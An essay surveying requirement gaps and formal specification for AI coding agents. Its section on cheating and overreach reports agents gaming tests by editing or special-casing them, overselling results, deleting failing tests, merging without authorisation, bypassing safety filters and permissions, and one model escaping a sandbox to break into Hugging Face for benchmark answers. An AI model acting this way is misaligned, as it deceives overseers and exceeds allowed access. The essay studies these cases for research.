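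Formal verification helps with some specification problems more than others. Conflicting requirements block the proof because no program can satisfy them all, but a missing requirement makes the proof easier because there is less to prove. Writing the specification in a formal language removes ambiguity by forcing someone to choose one reading, though they can formalize the wrong reading as easily as the right one. A proof also doesn't show whether the specification is still current. If overtime law changes, the theorem that a payroll program meets its old specification remains true, even though the program may no longer comply with the law.

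### Whether anyone can certify that nothing is missing

Certifying that a requirement gap is closed would mean showing that the requirements permit exactly the behavior that the responsible people would accept. Krentsel and colleagues give three reasons why they think this is generally impossible. People can often judge a particular result more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgment. They also learn what they want by seeing results. For example, a manager may not realize that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out a four-figure one. Finally, nobody can consider every situation in which the program might run and record whether its behavior would be acceptable.

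The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made several of these points long before coding agents existed, at a 1985 symposium on accidental nuclear war. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a program that must split a number C into factors. The specification is to produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets it, then tries 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. After the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, −1 and −14 still meet the specification. Requiring both factors to be greater than 1 would exclude that answer too, but then no program could meet the specification for 13 or any other prime.

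Smith's other example is a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer asks for an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a volume of half a cubic meter, and limits on power and cost. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might something that weighs more than a ton or flings projectiles when the door opens. The specification is also too strict, because a good refrigerator violates it when unplugged or when somebody puts a running toaster inside. Human contracts work because both sides interpret them using common sense, which Smith thought could never be written out in full.

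Smith concluded that a proof shows only agreement between two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, and wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson makes a similar point in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, and adds that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

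Smith also asked whose intent counts. In the missile-warning systems the symposium addressed, the public wants peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defense, and the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician must write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program may do just what the technician intended. Defining intent as what the responsible people want doesn't settle the question when those people disagree.

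A related difficulty is that nobody can list in advance everything in the world that might stop an action from working. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) gives the example of a rule that people can cross a river by getting into a boat and propelling it to the other side. The rule fails if the boat leaks or has no oars. One can add those exceptions, but a critic can always think of another.

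McCarthy's later article *Missionaries and Cannibals* describes a character who resembles a modern coding agent. The puzzle is to get six people across a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. An "inventive dunce" suggests a bridge half a mile upstream, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. After the puzzler excludes bridges, the dunce suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. McCarthy's remedy was circumscription, a form of reasoning that assumes nothing relevant exists beyond what the problem and common knowledge imply. Anyone who later learns of a bridge has to withdraw any conclusion that assumed there was none. For real problems, McCarthy therefore treated such conclusions as conjectures, which are useful but can't certify anything.

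The point about listing every case is the weakest part of the argument, since a general rule can cover infinitely many cases. For example, "the output is a permutation of the input" covers every list. It is harder to know whether people would accept what the rule implies in cases they haven't considered. Krentsel and colleagues consider querying a model trained on people's past judgments, but two such models can match every recorded judgment and still give different answers for the next case.

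The point about learning from results seems much stronger. If people form some of their wishes only after they see the program work, even careful questioning beforehand could not have uncovered them.

However, the argument is only about certification. A requirement gap can be closed, or be too small to matter, even if no one can prove it. The argument also includes no estimate of how large the gap usually is, and the gap may well be negligible for a small, stable function with a short specification.

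### Cheating, misreading and inventing

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make its refund service faster and have it handle urgent refunds first. The agent could go wrong in several ways.

An AI coding assistant told to make a service faster might remove the locks that stop two requests from changing the same account at once. The service gets faster, and the tests pass because none of them sends two requests at the same moment. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check by exploiting a difference between what the check measures and what people wanted.

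Or the agent might take "urgent" to mean the largest refunds when the company meant the oldest. This would be an honest misreading, because the agent gains nothing from the wrong interpretation.

The agent might also make the service silently drop duplicate refund requests, although nobody asked for this and some customers are owed two identical refunds. Krentsel and colleagues class such invented requirements as hallucinations, along with invented facts about the environment, as when code calls a compression library that doesn't exist.

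One way to distinguish reward hacking from the other failures is to check whether the wrong behavior was kept because it scored better. Removing the locks scored better, so a longer search for speed makes that failure more likely, but it doesn't make misreading "urgent" more likely. Krentsel and colleagues stress that reward hacking doesn't require any wish to deceive. In a standard example, a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dust it picks up may dump the dust back out and collect it again.

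Their definition of reward hacking is narrower than most people's. It covers programs that exploit a requirement gap or a model gap, but not programs that break a written requirement and still pass because the check is weak. Most measurements of reward hacking count both kinds of program.

### How often coding agents cheat

Cheating is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a program that passes the tests may be a correct solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that a program can pass only by violating the written description of the task. The researchers took tasks from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the descriptions. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the tests contain both the right answer and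 a wrong one, so they also contradict each other. For SWE-bench, the researchers confirmed that the known correct solution failed the altered tests.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure. In the main experiments, their instructions were to follow the description, to leave the tests unmodified, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave these results:

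| Tasks | Instructions | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict, with a way to flag the task for a human and quit | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Loose | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict | 1% |

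Some agents edited the tests. Others recognized the test inputs and returned the expected answers only for those inputs. A few methods were more ingenious, such as returning an object that compares as equal to anything, or counting calls to a function so that the same input could produce a different answer the second time.

The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the description and also to pass all the tests. It was impossible to do both, so cheating under those instructions is partly a response to conflicting requirements. The strict instructions, which had no such conflict, nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the small, single-file problems of LiveCodeBench but not on the larger SWE-bench tasks. A prompt that prevents cheating in one setting may therefore not prevent it in another.

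Changing the setup also reduced cheating. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated it but made the agents worse at the original, possible tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still treat the test inputs as special cases. Letting agents flag a task and quit worked well for OpenAI's models but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1.

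These rates come from 2025 models on tasks that nobody could complete honestly, so they don't indicate how often current agents cheat in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. Some came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. A language model checked each session against a detailed rubric for "overselling", in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is, and "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakens testing or review without permission. It marked a case as severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences.

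In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% severe overselling, compared with 0.0% and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. In one case, an agent asked to update a set of tests deleted a failing one, then reported with a green check mark that it had converted the tests.

A team that runs 1,000 sessions a week would see about 19 severe cases of monitor evasion at the SWE-chat rate and almost none at Transluce's. The reason for the difference isn't clear, because the users, tasks and models all differed. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models because each one ran on a different, non-random set of sessions. The judge was itself a model and can make mistakes, although Zhang's team designed the rubric to avoid false alarms in severe cases. The categories also don't match reward hacking exactly, since an agent can oversell its work without cheating in the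 code.

Anthropic has published figures for its own models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's June report, in which 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

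Anthropic reports in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) that the new model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic also caught the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, counting only the cases that the monitoring caught. A completion is a single response from the model, and a coding session can contain hundreds of them. If sessions averaged 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% could affect as many as 2% of sessions. The figure therefore can't be compared with Transluce's.

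### Whether better models will solve the problem

The requirement gap may matter less as models improve, because a good enough model should leave some memory free without being told to, as a good engineer does. The developers' figures partly support this. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra keeps track of the original request and earlier constraints as a task changes, while earlier models sometimes lost track of them.

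But many of the failures in this section don't look like failures of understanding. Zhang found agents that reasoned they shouldn't disable a test and then disabled it anyway. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity benchmark exploited a previously unknown flaw in its sandbox to reach the internet. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the benchmark's answers. Krentsel and colleagues point out that the task rewarded obtaining the solutions without requiring the model to derive them inside the sandbox. A model able to do this could presumably have worked out that its evaluators wanted it to solve the problems itself.

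An AI model's behavior depends on what its training rewarded as well as on what it understands. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well on a check. If a training task has a faulty check, a model that exploits the fault gets a higher score than one that does what the designers meant. After incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misbehavior, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

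The same pressure exists when a developer uses an agent to search for the best program. Suppose 1 in 100 of the agent's programs contains a shortcut that passes every test and scores better than any program without one. If the attempts are independent, a loop that tries 50 programs and keeps the best has about a 40% chance of keeping one with a shortcut. With a better model that takes a shortcut only once in 1,000 programs, the chance falls to about 5%, but it rises to 63% if the developer uses that model to try 1,000 programs. Jitskit's agent went through about 12 rounds without progress before it found the seed trick.

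So the optimistic view seems about right for a single request to a good model, where nothing favors a shortcut over an honest answer. It is much less convincing for long searches against a fixed score, which is how people increasingly use these models to make code faster. A second model reviewing the code may help, but Lorica (2026) observes in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that a reviewer working from the same incomplete requirements may miss the same problems.

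If a company has never decided what it wants, a model can only guess or ask. For example, the company may not have decided whether restoring an old backup should bring back a file that someone has since deleted. Krentsel and colleagues use this example to argue that more capable models will leave gaps that are rarer, more specific and harder to find.

### Doing more than anyone asked

An agent that acts on what it thinks people want will sometimes do things they don't want. Some agents in Transluce's data merged their changes into a project's main branch without authorization, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved the work. In the permission problems that Anthropic reported, the model also went beyond what the user had allowed while trying to finish the user's task.

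An agent can be wrong about the environment it is running in. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three in which Claude models had reached the internet through a partner's misconfigured system and gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, and they treated what they found as part of the exercise. Krentsel and colleagues note that the requirements did not oblige the models to stop when the environment contradicted its description.

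Following instructions exactly as written doesn't solve the problem either. Smith observed that armies punish soldiers for following some orders blindly, because people who give instructions rely on others to use judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. A developer wants an agent to fill in the obvious details and ask about the rest, but rarely writes down which details it should ask about.

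An ordinary postcondition doesn't catch this kind of failure because it describes only the result, not what else the program might do. A sorting function that returned the right list and also deleted the customer database would satisfy both conditions from the sorting example. To exclude it, the specification has to state what must stay the same. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered this problem in 1969, when they tried to describe the effects of actions in logic and found that they also had to express everything an action leaves unchanged. They called it the frame problem. Dafny deals with a small part of it by making programmers list the objects in memory that a method may modify and rejecting methods that modify any others. A coding agent with a command line, network access and a user's password can change far more than the objects in a program's memory, so the corresponding list is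 much harder to write.

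## Turning what someone wants into a specification

Most requests to a coding agent are a sentence or two of English, and nobody can prove that a program meets a sentence of English. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) is named for the missing step, which is translating an informal statement of what someone wants into specifications that a machine can check. Autoformalization, the machine translation of mathematical or technical prose into a formal language, starts from a text that is supposed to be complete, but a request for a program is usually incomplete, so whoever formalizes it also has to find out what it left open.

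Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], some users would expect [1, 2, 3, 4]. Others would expect [1, 3, 4], with 2 removed entirely because it occurs more than once. A typical model writes a one-line program that keeps one copy of each number, so anyone who wanted [1, 3, 4] gets plausible code that does the wrong thing.

### Four levels of specification

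Lahiri describes four levels of specification, from a single test to a language whose descriptions a compiler can turn directly into programs. The first three examples below are for a user who wants [1, 3, 4].

| Level | Example | Cost to the user | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | A moment's thought for each case | Programs that are wrong on the listed cases |
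| Code contracts, which the computer checks as the program runs | Every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input, and every such number is in the output | Reading a line or two of code, and a slower program | Wrong outputs on whatever inputs turn up |
| Logical contracts, which a program verifier proves | The same condition, for all lists | Learning a specification language, and getting a proof | Programs that break the condition on any input |
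| Domain-specific languages | A description of a data format | Building the language and its compiler, once | Programs that differ from the description |

A program can pass the test in the table and mishandle every other list. The postcondition covers every list, but it permits the output [4, 1, 1, 3], which contains all the numbers that occur exactly once in the input and no others. Lahiri's wording doesn't mention order or repetition.

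Logical contracts take more work as programs grow. Cadar and Roychoudhury (2025) point out in *AI for Program Verification* that a proof needs specifications for a system's individual parts, often much larger than the code, even when people have documented what the whole system should do. They propose that agents infer these specifications from documentation and developers' discussions, which earlier tools could hardly use.

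Lahiri's example of the fourth level is 3DGen, in which language-model agents translate the prose of internet standards into 3D, a language for describing binary data formats. A compiler called EverParse turns each description into a parser, which is a program that reads the format. EverParse guarantees that the parser matches the description and uses memory safely. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 network formats. Nobody has to verify each parser separately, but if an agent mistranslates the standard, the compiler will produce a correct parser for the wrong format. The method also works only where somebody has already built a language like 3D.

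Lahiri suggests starting with tests at the points where models are most likely to misread a request, and doing more only where reliability requires it. This seems sensible, though much of the evidence comes from Lahiri's own group at Microsoft Research, which built 3DGen, TiCoder and nl2postcond.

### Clarifying a request with tests

Lahiri and colleagues introduced TiCoder in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the later version, which works like this:

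1. The user describes a function in English.
2. The model writes many candidate programs and many candidate tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected output.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
4. The user answers that the expected output is right, that it is wrong, or that the function isn't meant to handle that input.
5. TiCoder drops the candidates that contradict the answer, then returns to step 3 with those that remain.
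6. After a set number of questions, the user gets a ranked list of the surviving programs, along with the approved tests.

In one TiCoder example, the user wants a function that recognizes lowercase words joined by an underscore. TiCoder asks whether "aa_bb_cc" should count, and the user, who had exactly two words in mind, says no. The model's proposed test was wrong, but rejecting it still eliminates every candidate function that accepts three words.

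TiCoder counts how many candidate programs pass and fail each test, divides the smaller number by the larger, and picks the test with the highest score. If 60 candidates pass a test and 40 fail it, the score is 40/60, or 0.67. If all of them pass, the score is 0, and the user's likely answer would eliminate none of them. An even split removes half the candidates whichever way the user answers, so five such splits would reduce 100 candidates to about three.

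Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. Each task was to find the one correct program among five, where the other four contained real mistakes by GPT-3.5. Without TiCoder, the participants succeeded 40% of the time. When they first judged two tests as right or wrong, they succeeded 84% of the time and reported less mental effort. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement over 40%. The researchers had picked tests that would eliminate one or two of the wrong programs, so the study doesn't show how often a model would generate tests that useful.

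Supplying an answer was harder than judging one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone asked whether [1, 2, 4, 6] gives 0 correctly said yes, but half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3. After such a mistake, TiCoder drops every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues think that users must be able to skip a question.

On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, a version of GPT-4 wrote a correct program 67% of the time. TiCoder's top choice was correct 82% of the time after one yes-or-no question and 84% after five. The benchmark's reference solution supplied the answers in place of a user, and they were always correct, so real users would probably gain less. TiCoder can only choose among programs the model has written, and for about 13% of the problems none of the 100 candidates was correct.

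Those models are now several generations old. Newer ones write better code but still ask too few questions, according to *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The study used a benchmark of 419 programming tasks with something important left out and 80 complete ones, and allowed up to five questions per task. When left to decide for itself whether to ask, an agent built on GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the questions that the benchmark counts as necessary.

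Candidate programs may disagree because some have bugs, even when the request is clear, so their disagreement is an imperfect guide to what to ask. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method that bases its questions on such disagreement, asked 29% of the necessary questions with GPT-5.5, but only a fifth of the questions it asked were necessary.

In CONTRA, Fang and colleagues' own method, the model first lists possible questions, discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers, and writes two plausible answers to each of the rest. It then writes three programs for each answer, and CONTRA runs all six on the same inputs. CONTRA keeps the question if, on some input, at least two programs for one answer agree on an output and at least two for the other agree on a different output. A bug in a single program is therefore unlikely to make CONTRA keep a question.

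With GPT-5.5, CONTRA found 37% of the necessary questions, and half of the questions it asked were necessary. The models could think of most of the necessary questions within about four rounds of brainstorming, so the harder part was picking them out from the many others. The models ran at a low reasoning setting and might do better with more time. The benchmark supplied the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how developers would react to the questions.

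### Postconditions from comments

Unlike a test, which settles one case, a postcondition applies to every case. Programmers often explain what a function should do in a comment above it. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had models turn such comments into postconditions that a program can check as it runs, a task they call nl2postcond.

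For a comment about removing duplicates, GPT-4 wrote one postcondition for each reading. Seeing both could alert a programmer to the ambiguity. But the postcondition for the [1, 3, 4] reading required only that every number in the output occur exactly once in the input. An empty list meets that condition, just as it met the faulty sorting specification. Lahiri's later version excludes the empty list by also requiring the output to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input.

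The models were more accurate when asked for less. When GPT-4 was asked to capture the whole purpose of a function, 63% of its postconditions were correct. This rose to 77% when it was asked to capture just one aspect, but on average these caught only about half of a set of deliberately faulty programs, compared with 85% for those written to capture the whole purpose.

Endres and colleagues then used Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs from Java projects that includes each program before and after the fix. Across two models and two prompts, the postconditions caught 64 of 525 bugs, or 12%. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it held on the fixed program and failed on the buggy one when the project's tests ran. Those tests included ones already known to trigger the bug, so finding a triggering input was not part of the task.

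One of the bugs was in Apache Commons CLI, a library that formats help text. The comment defines `width` as the number of characters per line, but the code miscounted the indentation and made every line after the first too long. GPT-4 was given the comment but not the code, and it wrote a postcondition requiring every line to be at most `width` characters long. Another bug was in Apache Commons Math, where a function that reverses the direction of a line kept only about ten digits of precision. GPT-4's postcondition required the new direction to be exactly the negative of the old one.

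Both postconditions came from what the code was supposed to do. Daikon, an older tool, infers postconditions from what a program does when it runs, so it tends to treat a bug as intended behavior. Endres and colleagues ran it on 101 bugs that nl2postcond or another tool had caught. It produced distinguishing postconditions for three, and two of those were wrong in general. This is a reason to be cautious about having agents infer specifications from existing code.

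Later models caught more of the historical bugs. A rerun of nl2postcond in *SpecMind* (2026) caught between 16% and 28% of a sample of 384. *SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) reports in its revised results that GPT-5.5 caught 233 of 726, compared with 88 for GPT-4o. On 29 bugs from fixes proposed since July 2025, however, both models caught only four. That sample is small, but the models may have seen fixes for the older bugs in training, since those bugs have been public for years.

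SpecProbe also lets the model save values from before the function runs. In one case, a function was supposed to "consume" a piece of text, meaning it had to move the reading position forward. An nl2postcond assertion had access only to the final position, so it compared that position with itself minus the length of the result, which doesn't show whether the position moved. SpecProbe saved the old position and compared it with the new one. GPT-4o caught 88 bugs using SpecProbe's format, but only 57 using Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction of nl2postcond.

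Generated postconditions are still often incomplete. In *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026), the postconditions GPT-5 wrote for functions from real projects were complete in at most 17% of Python tasks and 43% of Java tasks. A postcondition also doesn't specify which inputs are valid. This matters little when a test supplies the input, but a program verifier checks every possible input and may report a failure on one that no caller would use. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), models therefore write preconditions too.

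### Translating written requirements

Two systems from 2025 try to turn prose requirements into verified programs. One keeps the specification close to English so that users can check it, and the other has a model write assertions directly in C.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a system that checks Ansible programs against a "formal query" such as `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. Ansible is a language in which an administrator's computer, the controller, configures remote machines. A request to copy a file from /path/a to /path/b could therefore mean copying it within the remote machine, from the controller to the remote machine, or from the remote machine to the controller. The word "remote" in the query removes this ambiguity. When the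 researchers tested the plain request, they meant a copy within the remote machine, but all six models they tried wrote programs that copied from the controller.

The query language also hides details that a user might not know. The user can write "install numpy", and a hand-built knowledge base supplies the package's name on each operating system.

Councilman and colleagues had the six models write 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, and 334 were correct. Astrogator accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. Because most of the programs were incorrect, about one in five of those it accepted was wrong.

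Of the 70 wrong programs that Astrogator accepted, 49 were meant to copy a file within the remote machine. They copied it from the controller instead, which gives the right result if the controller has an identical file. Astrogator accepts programs that work under an extra assumption like this and lists the assumption for the user to approve, but the evaluation didn't include that step. Another seven did something that the query didn't forbid. For example, one task was to create a file if it didn't already exist, and some programs overwrote an existing file. The researchers wrote all the queries by hand, so the results don't show how well a model would write them.

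*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecVerify, a system that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet an English requirement and the C code. The model writes a human-readable intermediate version of the requirement, then turns it into assertions. A tool called ESBMC checks whether anything the program could do within a limited number of steps would violate them.

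The researchers tested SpecVerify on nine aerospace systems from Lockheed Martin, with 58 requirements in total. Specialists using NASA's tools had previously formalized 54 of these, and Claude formalized all 58. Claude's version was logically equivalent to the specialists' for 46 of the 58 (79%). ESBMC completed verification for 27 requirements (46.5%), the same number as NASA's tool, and most of the rest timed out. The programs were short (41 to 251 lines).

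Some of the differences had more to do with the requirements documents than with the model's ability to handle logic. One document oversimplified how the system compares three redundant signals and got part of it wrong, which SpecVerify had no way to detect. For another system, the specialists had added an assumption that the aircraft weighs more than zero, but the document didn't include it and the model didn't add it.

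SpecVerify also exposed an error that NASA's tool had missed in a program that finds the middle of three signals. The program chooses the signal closest to their average, which always works in exact arithmetic. With signals of about 1.8 × 10²⁴, 2.0 and 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, rounding makes the two small signals appear equally far from the average, and the program chose the wrong one. NASA's tool had assumed exact arithmetic, so this was a model gap, and a better statement of the requirement would not have revealed it.

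### Specifying a key-value store in stages

The key-value store from the benchmark incident shows how a specification can grow. The store has two operations: `put(k, v)` saves the value v under the key k, and `get(k)` returns the value saved under k.

Suppose the user starts with a test: after `put("a", 1)`, `get("a")` must return 1. A program that always returns 1 passes.

The obvious generalization is that reading any key immediately after writing a value to it returns that value. This rules out the program that always returns 1 and the seed trick from the incident. But it allows a store that holds only one value, which every `put` overwrites and every `get` returns, regardless of the key. After `put("a", 1)` and `put("b", 2)`, `get("a")` returns 2 instead of 1.

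The next requirement is therefore that writing one key leaves all the others unchanged. Like SpecProbe's example, this needs a record of the earlier state to compare with the new one. It excludes the one-value store but allows a store that deletes each value after the first read, because only `put` is restricted in what it can change so far. Requiring that reading changes nothing excludes that store too.

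Together, these requirements guarantee that a read returns the last value written to its key, however many operations come in between. A write sets the key's value, and only another write to the same key can change it.

A store that keeps everything in memory meets all these requirements but loses everything in a power cut. So the user might add a requirement that after a crash, every key must have the value from its last completed write. This is slightly too strict, because if the power fails after a new value has reached the disk but before `put` has finished, the store would have to return the old value. No program can eliminate that moment, so any attempt at a proof would fail.

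The specification should require that an interrupted `put` leave the key it was writing with either the old value or the new one. Making an exception for that key would be easy, but it would allow a mix of the two values. If the power failed while the store was changing a customer's name from "Alice Jones" to "Carol Smith", the store could come back with "Carol Jones".

In the full specification, S is the table of keys and values, and old(S) is the table just before the operation:

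```
get(k):      returns old(S)[k], and S = old(S)
put(k, v):   S[k] = v, and S[j] = old(S)[j] for every j ≠ k
crash during put(k, v):
             S[k] is old(S)[k] or v, and S[j] = old(S)[j] for every j ≠ k
crash at any other time:
             S = old(S)
```

The user still has to decide what counts as a crash. A store that hands each value to the operating system without waiting for the disk can survive a crash of its own program but lose data in a power cut. The specification also doesn't limit time or memory, or cover two clients writing at once. It doesn't require `put` to finish, so a store that hangs forever on the first write would satisfy the specification.

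### When the user cannot read logic

Many people who want a key-value store could not tell whether the specification above is right. A model can write it for them, but Councilman and colleagues argue that only the user can confirm that it matches their intent, because nobody else knows what they intended.

Astrogator, a verifier by Councilman and colleagues, uses specifications that read like English. This lets users check the whole specification, but they may also assume that it means what it would mean in English. Most people would take "if the file does not exist, create it" to mean that an existing file should be left alone. Under Astrogator's rule for such conditions, the query didn't require this, so the verifier accepted programs that overwrote the file. Councilman and colleagues suggest changing the rule, but they evaluated the verifier and not whether users understand the queries.

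Another option is to ask about concrete cases, as TiCoder does. A shop owner who can't read the formula for an interrupted write can still say whether a power cut should be allowed to turn Alice Jones into Carol Jones. The user study suggests that such questions should propose an answer for the user to judge. But the method depends on somebody thinking of the right cases. In the store example, each new requirement came from imagining a wrong program that the existing ones allowed. A model can imagine such programs too, although CONTRA's results suggest that it will miss many of the questions worth asking.

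Users also need a record of what they decided. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming tool that keeps design decisions in a "Decision Bank" and groups tests by the decision they check. When a test fails, the user can see which decision is affected without reading the code.

For a small program whose faults are easy to fix, it is probably enough to ask a few questions and turn the answers into tests. For a payment system or an aircraft, somebody who can read logic should be responsible for the formal text, and people who know the business or the aircraft should decide what should happen in each case. Wang and colleagues note that verification engineers and domain experts normally clear up misunderstandings by talking to each other. SpecVerify produces an intermediate version that they could discuss, but in the experiment nobody reviewed it before the next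 step.

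## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A verifier can check a program against its specification, but there is usually no better specification to check that one against. Only the user knows what they wanted, which is why Lahiri counts validating specifications among the most important open problems. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, argues that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the outside world, so better languages and tools can't easily settle it. That seems right, but tools can still show people what a specification allows and forbids, which makes many mistakes easy to recognize.

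### Four kinds of fault

A specification that is too weak allows programs that nobody wants. The proof still succeeds, so even specialists can miss the fault. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the items two arrays have in common. It required every item in the result to be in both arrays, and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it for any two arrays. The corrected version requires an item to be in the result exactly when it is in both arrays.

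A specification that is too strong forbids something acceptable, and in the worst case nothing can satisfy it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed, but no proof of it will compile. As with the square-root program in Dafny, the failure alone doesn't reveal the cause. A specification that is only slightly too strong may cause no failure. If it needlessly requires sorted output, somebody can still write a program that sorts and prove it correct, and the only sign of the mistake is the unnecessary work.

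Contradictory requirements often conflict only in unusual cases. A refund service might have to pay every approved refund on the day of approval, and also never pay a customer more than $500 in a day. The service can follow both rules until the company approves a $600 refund. Tests with small refunds would never reveal the conflict, but an attempt to prove that the service follows both rules would fail, and a solver can search for an input for which no output is allowed.

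A contradiction in the precondition makes the proof easier. Suppose a search function requires a sorted array, and somebody writes this as "for any positions i and j, a[i] < a[j]", forgetting to add that i comes before j. When i and j are the same position, this requires a[i] < a[i], which is never true, so only an empty array meets the precondition. Any program that handles the empty array correctly then has a valid proof, whatever it does with other arrays. Logicians call such a theorem vacuously true. Checking whether one ordinary input, such as [1, 2, 3], meets the precondition is enough to catch the fault.

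Small differences between everyday notation and a formal language can cause any of these faults. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (January 2026), Tao described an inequality that the AI system AlphaProof proved very quickly. The Lean version used whole-number division, which turns 3/2 into 1, so the term n^(3/2) meant n. GitHub Copilot had written the formal statement, and Tao took the blame for not reviewing it carefully enough after it passed Lean's type checker.

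### Scoring a specification with broken programs

A more systematic check uses programs whose quality people already know. A good specification should accept the correct ones and reject the broken ones, which gives two scores:

```
soundness    = correct programs accepted / correct programs tried
completeness = broken programs rejected  / broken programs tried
```

Low soundness means that the specification is too strong, and low completeness means that it is too weak. (Logicians use both words in other senses.)

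Suppose a user wants a function that removes duplicates from a list of numbers and doesn't care about the order of the output. One correct program keeps the first copy of each number, another keeps the last copy, and a third returns the distinct numbers in increasing order. The weak specification below requires that no number occur twice in the output and that every number in the output be in the input. The adequate one also requires that every number in the input be in the output. Each of ten broken programs runs on two lists, and a specification rejects a program if either output violates it.

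| Broken program | Output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Output for [7, 7, 5] | Weak | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | [] | [] | accepts | rejects |
| Returns the input unchanged | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | [7, 7, 5] | rejects | rejects |
| Drops every number that occurs more than once | [1, 3, 4] | [5] | accepts | rejects |
| Returns only the first number | [1] | [7] | accepts | rejects |
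| Finds the right answer, then loses the last number | [1, 2, 3] | [7] | accepts | rejects |
| Removes a copy only if it directly follows the original | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | [7, 5] | rejects | rejects |
| Returns only the numbers that had duplicates | [2] | [7] | accepts | rejects |
| Overwrites later copies with 0 | [1, 2, 3, 0, 4] | [7, 0, 5] | rejects | rejects |
| Adds the input's length to the end of the right answer | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | [7, 5, 3] | rejects | rejects |
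| Counts the distinct numbers and returns 1 up to that count | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2] | rejects | rejects |

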